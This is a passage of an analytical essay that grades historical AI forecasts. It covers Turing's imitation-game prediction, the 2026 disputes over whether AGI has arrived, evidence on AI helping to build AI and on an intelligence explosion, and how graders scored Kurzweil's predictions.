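*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) instead criticizes experiments like these as a very simple version of the test, at which people themselves do badly. It argues that a machine should never score above 50%, because a perfect imitation would be indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen answer that people vary, so a machine can come closer than most of them to what an interrogator expects a human to be like. Either way, Turing's forecast sets only an upper limit on how often the interrogator is right, so a rate of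 27% meets it.

### Verdicts on the date, the capability and the language

Turing got the date wrong, as his forecast took roughly 75 years to come true instead of 50. "About fifty years" might include 2005 but not 2025, and judges around 2000 easily identified the machines.

In 1952 Turing gave a much longer estimate of "at least 100 years" before a machine would pass his test. This needn't contradict his earlier forecast, because fooling people as often as a man imitating a woman does is harder than limiting them to 70% correct identifications. If Jones and Bergen's result counts as a pass of the full test, Turing's 1950 forecast was too optimistic and his 1952 estimate was too pessimistic.

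The capability Turing forecast now exists. In games of two lengths with two American groups, interrogators correctly identified persona-prompted models well below 70% of the time, and a Finnish experiment produced a similar result. The main contrary result comes from an older model with an unhelpful prompt. A strict grader would make an exception for storage capacity, which Turing put at about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary home computers had about that much memory in 2000, so he judged the hardware well, but it wasn't enough. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which would take up about 400 times Turing's figure even at one binary digit each.

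Turing's prediction about language had failed by 2000. That year, a reporter for The Dartmouth put "think" in quotation marks when writing about computers, and Moor told the paper that machines often missed the point of a question. It isn't clear that much has changed. *Can I say, now machines can think?* would be an odd title for a 2023 paper if Turing had been right, and Temtsin and colleagues still put "think" in quotation marks in 2026. These are anecdotes, and a proper check would require asking educated people the same question about machines and thinking year after year. The 2023 American poll on which technologies count as AI doesn't measure this, because someone can call a spelling checker AI without believing that it thinks.

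Turing's second prediction remains unfulfilled if it refers to serious claims that a machine is thinking, because it is still easy to find people who dispute them. A defender of Turing could point out that people say a chatbot "is thinking" all the time, and that some companies display the word while a model works. Nobody objects to this casual use, but people also said it of slow computers in the 1990s.

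### How the test lost its standing

Within weeks of Jones and Bergen's first report in 2025, *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) cited it and concluded that the Turing test's historical role was coming to an end. Articles in *Nature* and *Communications of the ACM* later that year also proposed abandoning the test. Jones and Bergen now describe it as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen go further and treat it as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. Temtsin and colleagues still think the test matters for judging machine intelligence, and they deny that a machine has passed it.

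Some of this may be the AI effect. But the checks for a justified change of standard depend on whether anyone had found the weakness before a machine passed, and people had been finding weaknesses for decades. Turing himself conceded in 1950 that the game might be weighted too heavily against the machine, since a machine could think in a way quite unlike a person's and lose. In 1966, ELIZA showed that a very simple program could impress people.

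In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave the strongest argument that the test is too easy. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length. It could talk like a person by looking up its answers, but Block held that it would have no intelligence at all. There are far too many possible conversations for anyone to build such a machine, but the argument only requires it to be logically possible. If the argument works, passing the test can't guarantee that a machine is intelligent. Turing's defenders can reply that a pass may still be good evidence of intelligence, just as a good exam result is evidence of knowledge even though cheating is possible.

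Robert French argued in 1990 that the test was chauvinistic because it recognizes only intelligence that can converse with us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Turing treated passing the test as a good reason to credit a machine with intelligence, not as a requirement for it. Others doubted that the test was a useful goal for research. Blay Whitby asked in the title of a 1996 paper, cited by Moor, whether it was "AI's Biggest Blind Alley". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had chaired the Loebner Prize committee, wrote in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) that people had argued for half a century over whether the test was too easy or too hard.

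An early criticism can also be self-serving. Salon (2003) quoted Moor's remark that the test was "not very useful" to many AI scientists, because their projects had nothing to do with human language. The writer observed that working on such projects also excused researchers from the test, at which they had been "failing miserably". On this account, the field had begun to play down the test while its machines were failing it.

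A subtler change was to require more of a machine than Turing did. Around 2020, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry judged that the language model GPT-3 was not close to passing, partly because it "neither perceives nor acts". Turing had deliberately excluded perception and action by putting the contestants in another room and having them type, so that nobody would penalize a machine for its body. The requirement appeared before any machine had passed, so it wasn't a reaction to a success, but under it every text-only model in Jones and Bergen's experiment would have failed. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor also wanted a stricter test than five minutes of chat, and they wrote their rules into a bet.

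A critic who repeats Block's argument today is therefore moving the goalposts only if they once said that a machine that passed Turing's test would be thinking.

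## Have the forecasts partly come true?

Turing forecast that machines would acquire a single skill, and they did so about 25 years late. In 2026 several academics and executives made the much larger claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. Even if they are right, no singularity forecast has necessarily come true, because a machine with roughly human breadth of ability is still far less capable than the one I. J. Good described. But people who say the forecasts have partly come true usually start from the claim that AGI exists, so this section discusses it first.

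### The case that AGI is already here

The most carefully argued version is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026). It starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. No individual can do every such task, and everyone makes mistakes, yet we credit people with general intelligence based on how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues argue that if we judge language models by the same rule, we have to credit them too.

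Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarizes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They claim only that current models meet the first two. They say that few humans meet the third, so it can't be a condition for having general intelligence.

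Much of the comment answers objections. To the objection that models state falsehoods confidently, it replies that people have false memories. Models also need far more examples than a child does, but it argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength is as good as one who reached it in a year. Models don't set their own goals, but it argues that the Oracle at Delphi, imagined as answering correctly whenever someone asks, would be intelligent without setting any.

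Philosophers criticized the argument by Chen and colleagues in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as biased toward humans, yet their own definition is about what humans can do. That is awkward for them, though "almost all" in the definition probably leaves enough room to exclude moving one's limbs. Tim Maudlin raised a deeper objection by comparing judging intelligence to recognizing fruit in a grocery store. A glance is normally enough, but not once you know that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. He thinks we should likewise demand more evidence from a system that we know engineers built to produce humanlike output than from a person.

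Maudlin is right that where an answer comes from matters, as it does when a student might have copied. But when another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, he said no. He therefore needs to say what evidence about the mechanism he would accept, since otherwise no machine could ever pass.

Will Conner complained that the comment dismisses agency too quickly, because adapting to new situations may require forming new goals. His objection matters for AGI but hardly affects Good's forecast, because a machine that designed better machines only when asked could still start an intelligence explosion. Good himself imagined a machine oracle.

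*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Readers have come to expect much more of AGI than general intelligence, though the two phrases look interchangeable. Someone might therefore accept the argument about general intelligence and still find the headline overstated.

On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted without giving an argument that AGI had arrived, and he credited OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been only a little more cautious at the launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra*, he told reporters that AGI's arrival "might be about this model" and ended the briefing by welcoming them to the AGI era.

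Huang had made the claim before, that time in response to a specific definition. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a March interview in which the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed that AGI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said AI could already do this, adding that Fridman had not said the company had to last. He put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. A briefly popular app might meet Fridman's definition as Huang read it, but most people would not call the AI that made it a general intelligence on that basis alone.

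The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasts Huang's post with a same-day call by OpenAI's chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The two are compatible, since someone who thought AGI had arrived might want to slow down for that reason.

### The case against

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, since Nvidia sells the chips these models run on. Nobody can check his claim without a definition, though the incentive doesn't make it false.

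Marcus had already answered the *Nature* comment with two coauthors, Quattrociocchi and Capraro. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply, argues that AGI originally meant flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar conditions, and that Chen and colleagues weakened it to good performance on tests. It cites an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when the researchers had flagged the uncertainty.

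The experiment is good evidence that equal scores can come from different ways of judging. The historical charge that Chen and colleagues changed the meaning of AGI is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the meaning stayed broadly stable for many years, but Helen Toner describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" that was useful mainly because every real system was so far away. If she is right, there was no agreed standard to abandon, and Chen and colleagues chose one of several meanings already in circulation, though perhaps a lenient one.

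Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of the opposite fault. He helped write a definition of AGI but answered Huang with ten requirements from a bet, some of which Forrester thinks look more like superintelligence. Forrester says AGI is here because Astra meets the first of four stages that the firm set out in August 2025. Forrester deserves credit for defining the stages beforehand. However, its general definition requires software that acts autonomously across domains, while the first stage requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, so a system could reach that stage without being autonomous or especially general. Forrester also says the stage arrived a year earlier than anyone thought possible, although its own forecast window began in 2026.

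### Levels and scores

A single threshold allows only a yes-or-no answer, so some researchers have proposed scales. The best known comes from Google DeepMind. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that it rates a system by how many tasks it can do and how well it does them compared with skilled people. A "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one matches the 90th, and the top level outperforms everyone. The 2025 edition of the DeepMind paper rated current systems as "emerging", which is below "competent".

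Comparing machines with skilled people makes the test harder than comparing them with random people. Todd defends the harder test by arguing that employers don't hire random people. He listed things that models still did worse than almost anybody, such as managing a project for more than a few days, navigating websites and learning from long experience. He wrote before Astra appeared, so his list may not describe the newest models.

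In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the argument with a numerical score. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based the score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. They adapted tests designed for people to cover ten areas of intelligence, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

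| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two and a half years, but GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories. In August 2026, GPT-5's 57% was still the latest score on Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition. A skeptic who cites it to show how far AI is from AGI today is therefore using a measurement of a model released a year before Astra. The score also doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work, since the missing points might be much harder to get than the others.

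The result also depends on how the scores are combined. A simple average lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because it scored zero for long-term memory. A person with severe amnesia might also get zero, though we would not usually say that such a person lacked general intelligence.

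The main advantage of the scored definition is that its ten areas come from a theory that predates the dispute, so nobody can quietly drop an area after seeing that machines are bad at it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the definition for this but also finds that it doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the same definition to support requiring that kind of generalization. Marcus coauthored both the definition and their reply to Chen and colleagues. A future system could in principle score 100 and still fail the standard in that reply.

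Toner thinks such splits are to be expected. If machines had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, they would have met most definitions of AGI at about the same time. Because their abilities are uneven, she expects long gaps between meeting one definition and the next. Serious people can therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived or is a decade away without either group being wrong about the machines. She recommends naming specific milestones instead, such as AI research that needs no people.

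Good's forecast lends itself to this, because he described a machine, what it would do and what would follow.

### Do machines far surpass every intellectual activity of any human?

Current AI systems don't meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and the people who say that AGI has arrived mostly don't claim that they do. Chen and colleagues explicitly separate general intelligence from superintelligence, and Forrester calls its AGI "just barely competent". Even a system at the top level of DeepMind's AGI scale, which outperforms all humans, would not quite qualify, because Good's definition requires a machine to "far surpass" them.

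It is easy to show that any particular system falls short of his definition, because one intellectual activity at which some person can match it is enough. Many activities might qualify. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents failed to produce research that the original scientists would accept. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but only while he sat "babysitting it for three hours". This is an anecdote about a model older than Astra, and someone may well fix the problem soon, but fixing it would not be enough to meet the definition.

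Machines far surpass people at some activities, including recalling facts, and can use more languages than any person. They may now belong in Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier in parts of mathematics. But Good's definition requires them to far surpass people in every field.

### Do machines design better machines?

Here the evidence is stronger, although the AI companies produced most of it themselves.

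| Evidence | Finding | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | Claude wrote over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Anthropic's AI research and development | Claude "leads" 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, with its own models as raters (self-reported) |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Reached by September 2026 | OpenAI (self-reported) |
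| Two unpublished research questions | Agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results | Kirgis and colleagues (independent) |

The figure for code, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), is the least informative of the three company figures, because a program's length is a poor measure of its importance and somebody still has to decide what the code should do. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more striking, since leading work involves more than typing it out. However, Anthropic uses "leading" for work that Claude does under human supervision, and a model judging the work of its own model family may rate it too highly.

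In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI defined its intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, as distinct from an intern, is March 2028.

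Machines now do a substantial part of the work of building better machines, but Good's argument requires more. In his 1962 essay, the engineers simply ask the machine for its successor. The companies describe something much closer to the teamwork between people and machines that Good expected to attract large grants by about 1980. It has arrived several decades late, and investors provide most of the money.

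### Has an explosion begun?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He meant that AI is helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Something like that is plainly under way. But the loop can exist without causing an intelligence explosion, just as a savings account can earn compound interest and still grow very slowly.

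Whether the loop explodes depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research 20% faster, but each step takes 30% more research than the last because the easy discoveries have already been made. Each step then takes 1.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.08 times as long as the one before, so progress slows even though AI speeds up research. If each generation makes research 50% faster instead, each step takes only 1.3 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.87 times as long as the one before. If these figures never changed, an unlimited number of steps would fit into seven and a half times the length of the first.

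The companies' figures provide some evidence about the help and very little about the growing difficulty. They also suggest less acceleration than one might think. If a machine did 26% of a project instantly, people would still need 74% of the original time for the rest, so the project would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, the machine would have to save half the time. This calculation is rough, because 26% of the work may not take 26% of the hours, and Claude also speeds up work that people lead. Still, it fits with Anthropic's own finding, also self-reported, of no sustained twofold acceleration.

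Good's standard for an explosion was progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". A doubling of speed might not meet that standard, and Anthropic has not found even a lasting doubling. Amodei's remark can therefore be true even if Good's standard has not been met.

It is harder to rule out that an explosion is in its early stages, when it would look like ordinary fast progress. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026) reports that more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote in a paper published that month that some tentative extrapolations suggest machines could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Earlier that year, Todd gave about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research would exist before 2029. These forecasts are serious warnings about the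 next few years, but they aren't evidence that the explosion has already happened. Extrapolations can also fail, as von Foerster's population formula did after fitting the data for decades.

### Have the predicted consequences followed?

I. J. Good expected machines to take over scientific problem-solving and people to no longer need to work. Vinge expected the human era to end. People still have jobs, and they still run the laboratories that build the machines.

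Halperin proposes using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to test forecasts of explosive AI growth before the growth arrives. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge higher interest. If investors believed that AI was about to make the economy grow explosively, real rates should already be rising. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates, so the 10% annual growth that heads of AI companies talk about would mean real rates near 10%. Halperin says that this rise has not happened.

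Real rates have risen, though, by three or four percentage points since 2021. The rise is poor evidence of whether investors have begun to expect transformative AI, because central banks were raising rates to fight inflation during the same period. The test also measures what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. In 2023 Halperin and his coauthors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI for decades, an expectation that would prove wrong if it arrived in 2028.

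Share prices are even less helpful. Nvidia fell 2% on the first day of trading after Huang's post, while companies that depend heavily on OpenAI rose. Halperin points out that if AI transformed the economy, Nvidia's share price could fall, because interest rates would rise and make distant profits worth less today.

As evidence against AGI, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That estimate is a forecast made before the newest systems existed. Even if it proves correct, low productivity growth wouldn't establish what AI can do, because employers may take years to reorganize their work around a new ability. Hendrycks and colleagues left economic effects out of their definition of AGI. Good, however, separately predicted that society would be transformed, and that hasn't happened, whatever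 the reason.

### What "partly true" can mean

People who call a forecast partly true may mean that only some of its claims came true. Good's 1965 paper does fairly well in this sense, if we ignore the dates, because today's systems share several features he expected of an ultraintelligent machine, such as neural circuitry and fluent language. But a system can have those features without being halfway to ultraintelligence.

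People who say a forecast partly came true may also mean that everything it described happened, but late. Simon's chess prediction came true late, with Deep Blue's win, and so did Turing's forecast about conversation, with language models. The machine Good predicted has not arrived, so nobody can yet tell whether his forecast is late or will never come true. Calling it late today assumes that he was right about where AI is heading.

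Most of the claims made in 2026 fit neither description and concern something weaker than what Good forecast. A machine that passes for an expert in many fields would have astonished people in 1965, but it is not an ultraintelligent machine. Good had allowed for a weaker outcome, in which machines hit a ceiling and were "merely fantastically useful" for work such as translation. Current models match that description rather well and go beyond it in mathematics and programming. There is no clear sign of the ceiling, so he may yet be right about the explosion. Still, proponents who cite today's chatbots as proof that Good was partly right are pointing to something close to what he expected if his forecast failed.

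Good's statement that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century still failed, because the century ended without one. If somebody switched on such a machine tomorrow, that would not change, though his argument for the intelligence explosion and his judgment that the machine was possible would both look much better.

Vinge's forecast is different because its window runs to the end of 2030. It could still come true on time if a machine with greater-than-human intelligence arrives by then. AGI in Chen and colleagues' sense would not be enough, since they claim only that machines have reached the human level. If abilities stay as uneven as Toner describes, graders may reach different verdicts depending on whether they use Vinge's 1993 wording or the stricter wording of 2010.

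## How graders turn vague forecasts into hits and misses

Vinge described the machine in two ways, and whether his forecast comes true may depend on which description a grader uses. A grader can explain that choice at length when judging one forecast, but needs rules for turning each forecast into a single entry when judging a hundred. Those rules can affect the score as much as the forecasts do. Graders have scored one set of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, all from the same book, at anywhere from 30% to 94% correct.

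### One date per forecast

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected the predictions. Ninety-five of them gave a timeline for AI. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of these as coming from experts and 33 as coming from non-experts, such as journalists and amateurs.

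The timelines came in too many forms to compare directly, so Armstrong reduced each to the year in which the forecaster expected "human level AI". For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and if a source reported several experts' opinions, he used the median expert's. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for some partial form of AI, Armstrong entered that date unchanged.

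These rules could produce three different years for Vinge's 1993 essay. The midpoint of his 2005 to 2030 window is 2017, a year Vinge never mentioned. "Within thirty years" gives 2023 if the grader treats it as an end date, or 2008 if the grader treats it as a range and takes the middle. Armstrong noted that he had to make judgment calls about this phrase. A midpoint is a reasonable summary for a graph of opinion, but it isn't a deadline, so anyone who used the graph to grade Vinge could have declared him wrong in 2018, twelve years before his window closes.

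Recording superintelligence and partial AI as the same event loses more information. Suppose two people both expect human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2060. If one publishes only the earlier date and the other only the later one, the database shows them disagreeing by twenty years, although they agree on both dates. Two people who expect very different machines in 2040 would appear to agree. A forecaster who correctly predicted a modest machine by 2000 would also be graded as having wrongly expected human-level AI by then. I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine would get the same label, although he had promised far more.

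Armstrong and Sotala defended the rule by saying that the list held few subhuman or superhuman machines, and roughly as many of one as of the other. If so, the errors should roughly cancel in an average. But they don't cancel in the spread, because entries that are too early or too late both widen it. The spread was a large part of their argument, since gaps of fifty years between experts were common and they took this as strong evidence that the experts were not forecasting well. I doubt that a more careful rule would have closed such large gaps, because it would have changed few entries, but some of the disagreement may come from the coding.

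In the best-known result, 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that forecasters choose a date about twenty years away because it makes their work seem important, but nobody can prove them wrong during their current careers. They called the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer that range. They tested and rejected a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

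One of Armstrong and Sotala's conclusions, that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. People who still cite the paper to show that experts know no more than anyone else about AI timelines are relying on that mistake.

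The similarity to failed forecasts also calls for some caution, because there were only fifteen failures and their target dates had to have passed by 2012. They were therefore bound to be forecasts with fairly short horizons. A forecast made in 1965 for 2040, for example, could not yet have failed.

### Whose forecasts get counted

A grader also has to find the forecasts, and the way they search can affect the result before they apply any rule. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a related set of 65 forecasts by individuals came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The futurists talked on the same mailing lists. MIRI's contractors assembled the original collection, one of those futurists co-founded MIRI, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared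 on a website MIRI had created.

This can matter even if nobody was dishonest. If ten members of a mailing list expect AI in twenty years because they have read one another's arguments, their ten dots on a graph represent something closer to one opinion. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with friends in machine learning might have found a fairly different set of forecasts, and he declined to draw strong conclusions from the pattern of dates.

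People who never gave a date are the most likely to be missing from the record of forecasts. Muehlhauser observed that the great majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level machines might come, and that doubters may have had less reason to write about it. The 1972 survey, in which 42% of computer scientists expected to wait more than fifty years, suggests that he was right. Published forecasts are also clustered in time. The searchers found only three by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The saying that AI has been twenty years away for seventy years is therefore based on bursts of enthusiastic forecasts with a long gap between them.

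### Kurzweil's marks

Ray Kurzweil is the easiest futurist to grade because he made so many short-range predictions. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in separate lists. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported that he divided the 2009 material into 108 predictions and judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct". In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

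Stuart Armstrong thought outsiders should do the grading. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the same material into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Eighteen people volunteered and nine took part, producing 531 ratings. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia produced another 204. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 assessors, and Slashdot reports the breakdown of their 3,078 ratings. In the table, "right" combines "entirely correct" and "essentially correct", or "true" and "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false".

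| Grading | Year forecast | Statements | Graders | Right | Wrong | Partial or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 2009 | 108 | Himself | 94% | – | – |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | Himself | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 9 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | A separate group | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 34 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

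Kurzweil's percentages are shares of his forecasts, while Armstrong's are shares of all the ratings, so a statement that many volunteers rated counts for more in Armstrong's. This makes little difference, since the result for 2009 hardly changed when Armstrong gave each of the nine assessors equal weight.

Both graders were lenient about lateness, so that doesn't explain the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and Armstrong's 42% either. Kurzweil counted a forecast as essentially correct if he expected it to come true within a few years, arguing that he had written about decades, not exact years. Armstrong told his assessors to accept anything that had happened by 2011.

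His other instructions were stricter. He told assessors to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood a prediction to mean, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. They were not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous. Kurzweil, by contrast, graded his own predictions knowing what he had meant by them, or what he had since come to think he meant.

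One of those sentences was "Most portable computers will not have keyboards." Kurzweil complained that a critic had marked it false. He argued that by 2009 most music players, cameras, phones, tablets and handheld games had no keyboard, and that all of these were portable computers. One of Armstrong's volunteers said in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* that the statement had been marked true. Another reader objected that notebooks had keyboards and still outsold tablets, and that phones shouldn't count because people didn't use them instead of notebooks.

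The graders agreed about the gadgets but disagreed about the words "portable computer". The forecast was plainly false if the term means a laptop, and plainly true if it means anything portable with a processor in it. Kurzweil's defense suggests a meaning between these two, because he said the full passage was about devices that "make phone calls, access the Web, monitor body functions, provide directions". Most cameras and music players of 2009 did few of those things. The devices that did were smartphones, and many of them, such as the BlackBerry, had small keyboards. On that reading, the forecast was a close call in 2009 and looked much better by 2011. I would count it as a hit, but only if the forecast is allowed two extra years.

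His defense of another forecast is harder to accept. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". In 2010 he called this true, partly because people carried devices in their shirt and jacket pockets, but a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the clothing. He also cited health monitors woven into underwear, which do fit the wording but were hardly common. Proponents can move the goalposts as well as skeptics, and forecasters who grade their own work can easily do so.

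Some of Kurzweil's wording was very safe. He predicted that "there will be" displays that project images directly onto the eyes, so a single product on sale or used by an army unit was enough to make him right. A critic who marked this false because few people owned one was grading a bolder forecast than Kurzweil had made. Readers of Armstrong's results pointed out that a phrase like "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or just sometimes Y, and that Kurzweil and his graders may have had different meanings in mind throughout.

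### How many forecasts are in a sentence

Different people divided the same pages of one book into 108, 147 or 172 predictions. The division can change the score even if everyone agrees on the facts. For example, Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. The prediction is a miss if graded as one forecast but scores 50% if split in two, because predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same counts as a hit.

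Splitting a forecast into separate claims can also hurt the forecaster. If he predicts a new device and three things people will do with it, and nobody builds the device, a grader might count one miss or four. A grader who requires every part of a paragraph to be right will fail one with four true sentences out of five, while a grader who counts sentences will give it 80%. Neither method is wrong, but a percentage means little unless the reader knows which one produced it.

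The larger problem is that "local roads will be conventional" counts as much as "roads will be intelligent". Armstrong told his assessors not to penalize triviality, reasonably, because almost anything looks obvious afterward. When one reader called the rise of China an easy prediction, another replied that people had once been just as sure about Japan. Armstrong concluded that even 30% was much better than chance, and that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Readers who asked for the chance rate were told that nobody had a decent way to establish one. Armstrong's criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is well supported, but without a chance rate, his judgment that Kurzweil is an acceptable prognosticator is an impression.

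Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, gave Kurzweil a far lower mark of 7%. The figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because he graded a list of predictions on Wikipedia rather than Armstrong's 172 statements. He chose that list because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited it in an article repeating Kurzweil's claim of 86%. Luu's marks for other people show that caution can raise a forecaster's score. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. The programmer Steve Yegge got only 50%, though Luu thought his general picture of the future was quite accurate.

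Luu's criticism of Kurzweil's method is more useful than the 7% figure. He argued that Kurzweil rounds the facts up to fit a curve. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. At that rate, a person's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged. Luu put the real gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil was predicting the same event for 2029. A grader can mark the 2001 forecast wrong without having to interpret a vague term like "portable computer".

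Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 were rated worse than those for 2009, as one would expect if errors in a growth curve build up over time. For 2019, 52% of the ratings were "false" without qualification. One commenter on Armstrong's earlier post noticed that the hardware forecasts had often missed completely, like the one that chips would be made of carbon nanotubes. Several software forecasts, such as live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true, but only in the last few years before the deadline. A grader who checked in 2015 would have rated the software forecasts more harshly, and might have concluded that Kurzweil understood software least.

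Kurzweil had one fair complaint about his critics, which was that some of them picked out a few misses and ignored the rest. He gave the example of a commentator who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones out of 147. The remedy is to grade the whole list or a random sample, as Armstrong did, and the results do not support Kurzweil's 86%. None of these gradings covers his forecasts for 2029 and 2045, which are still open.

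### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

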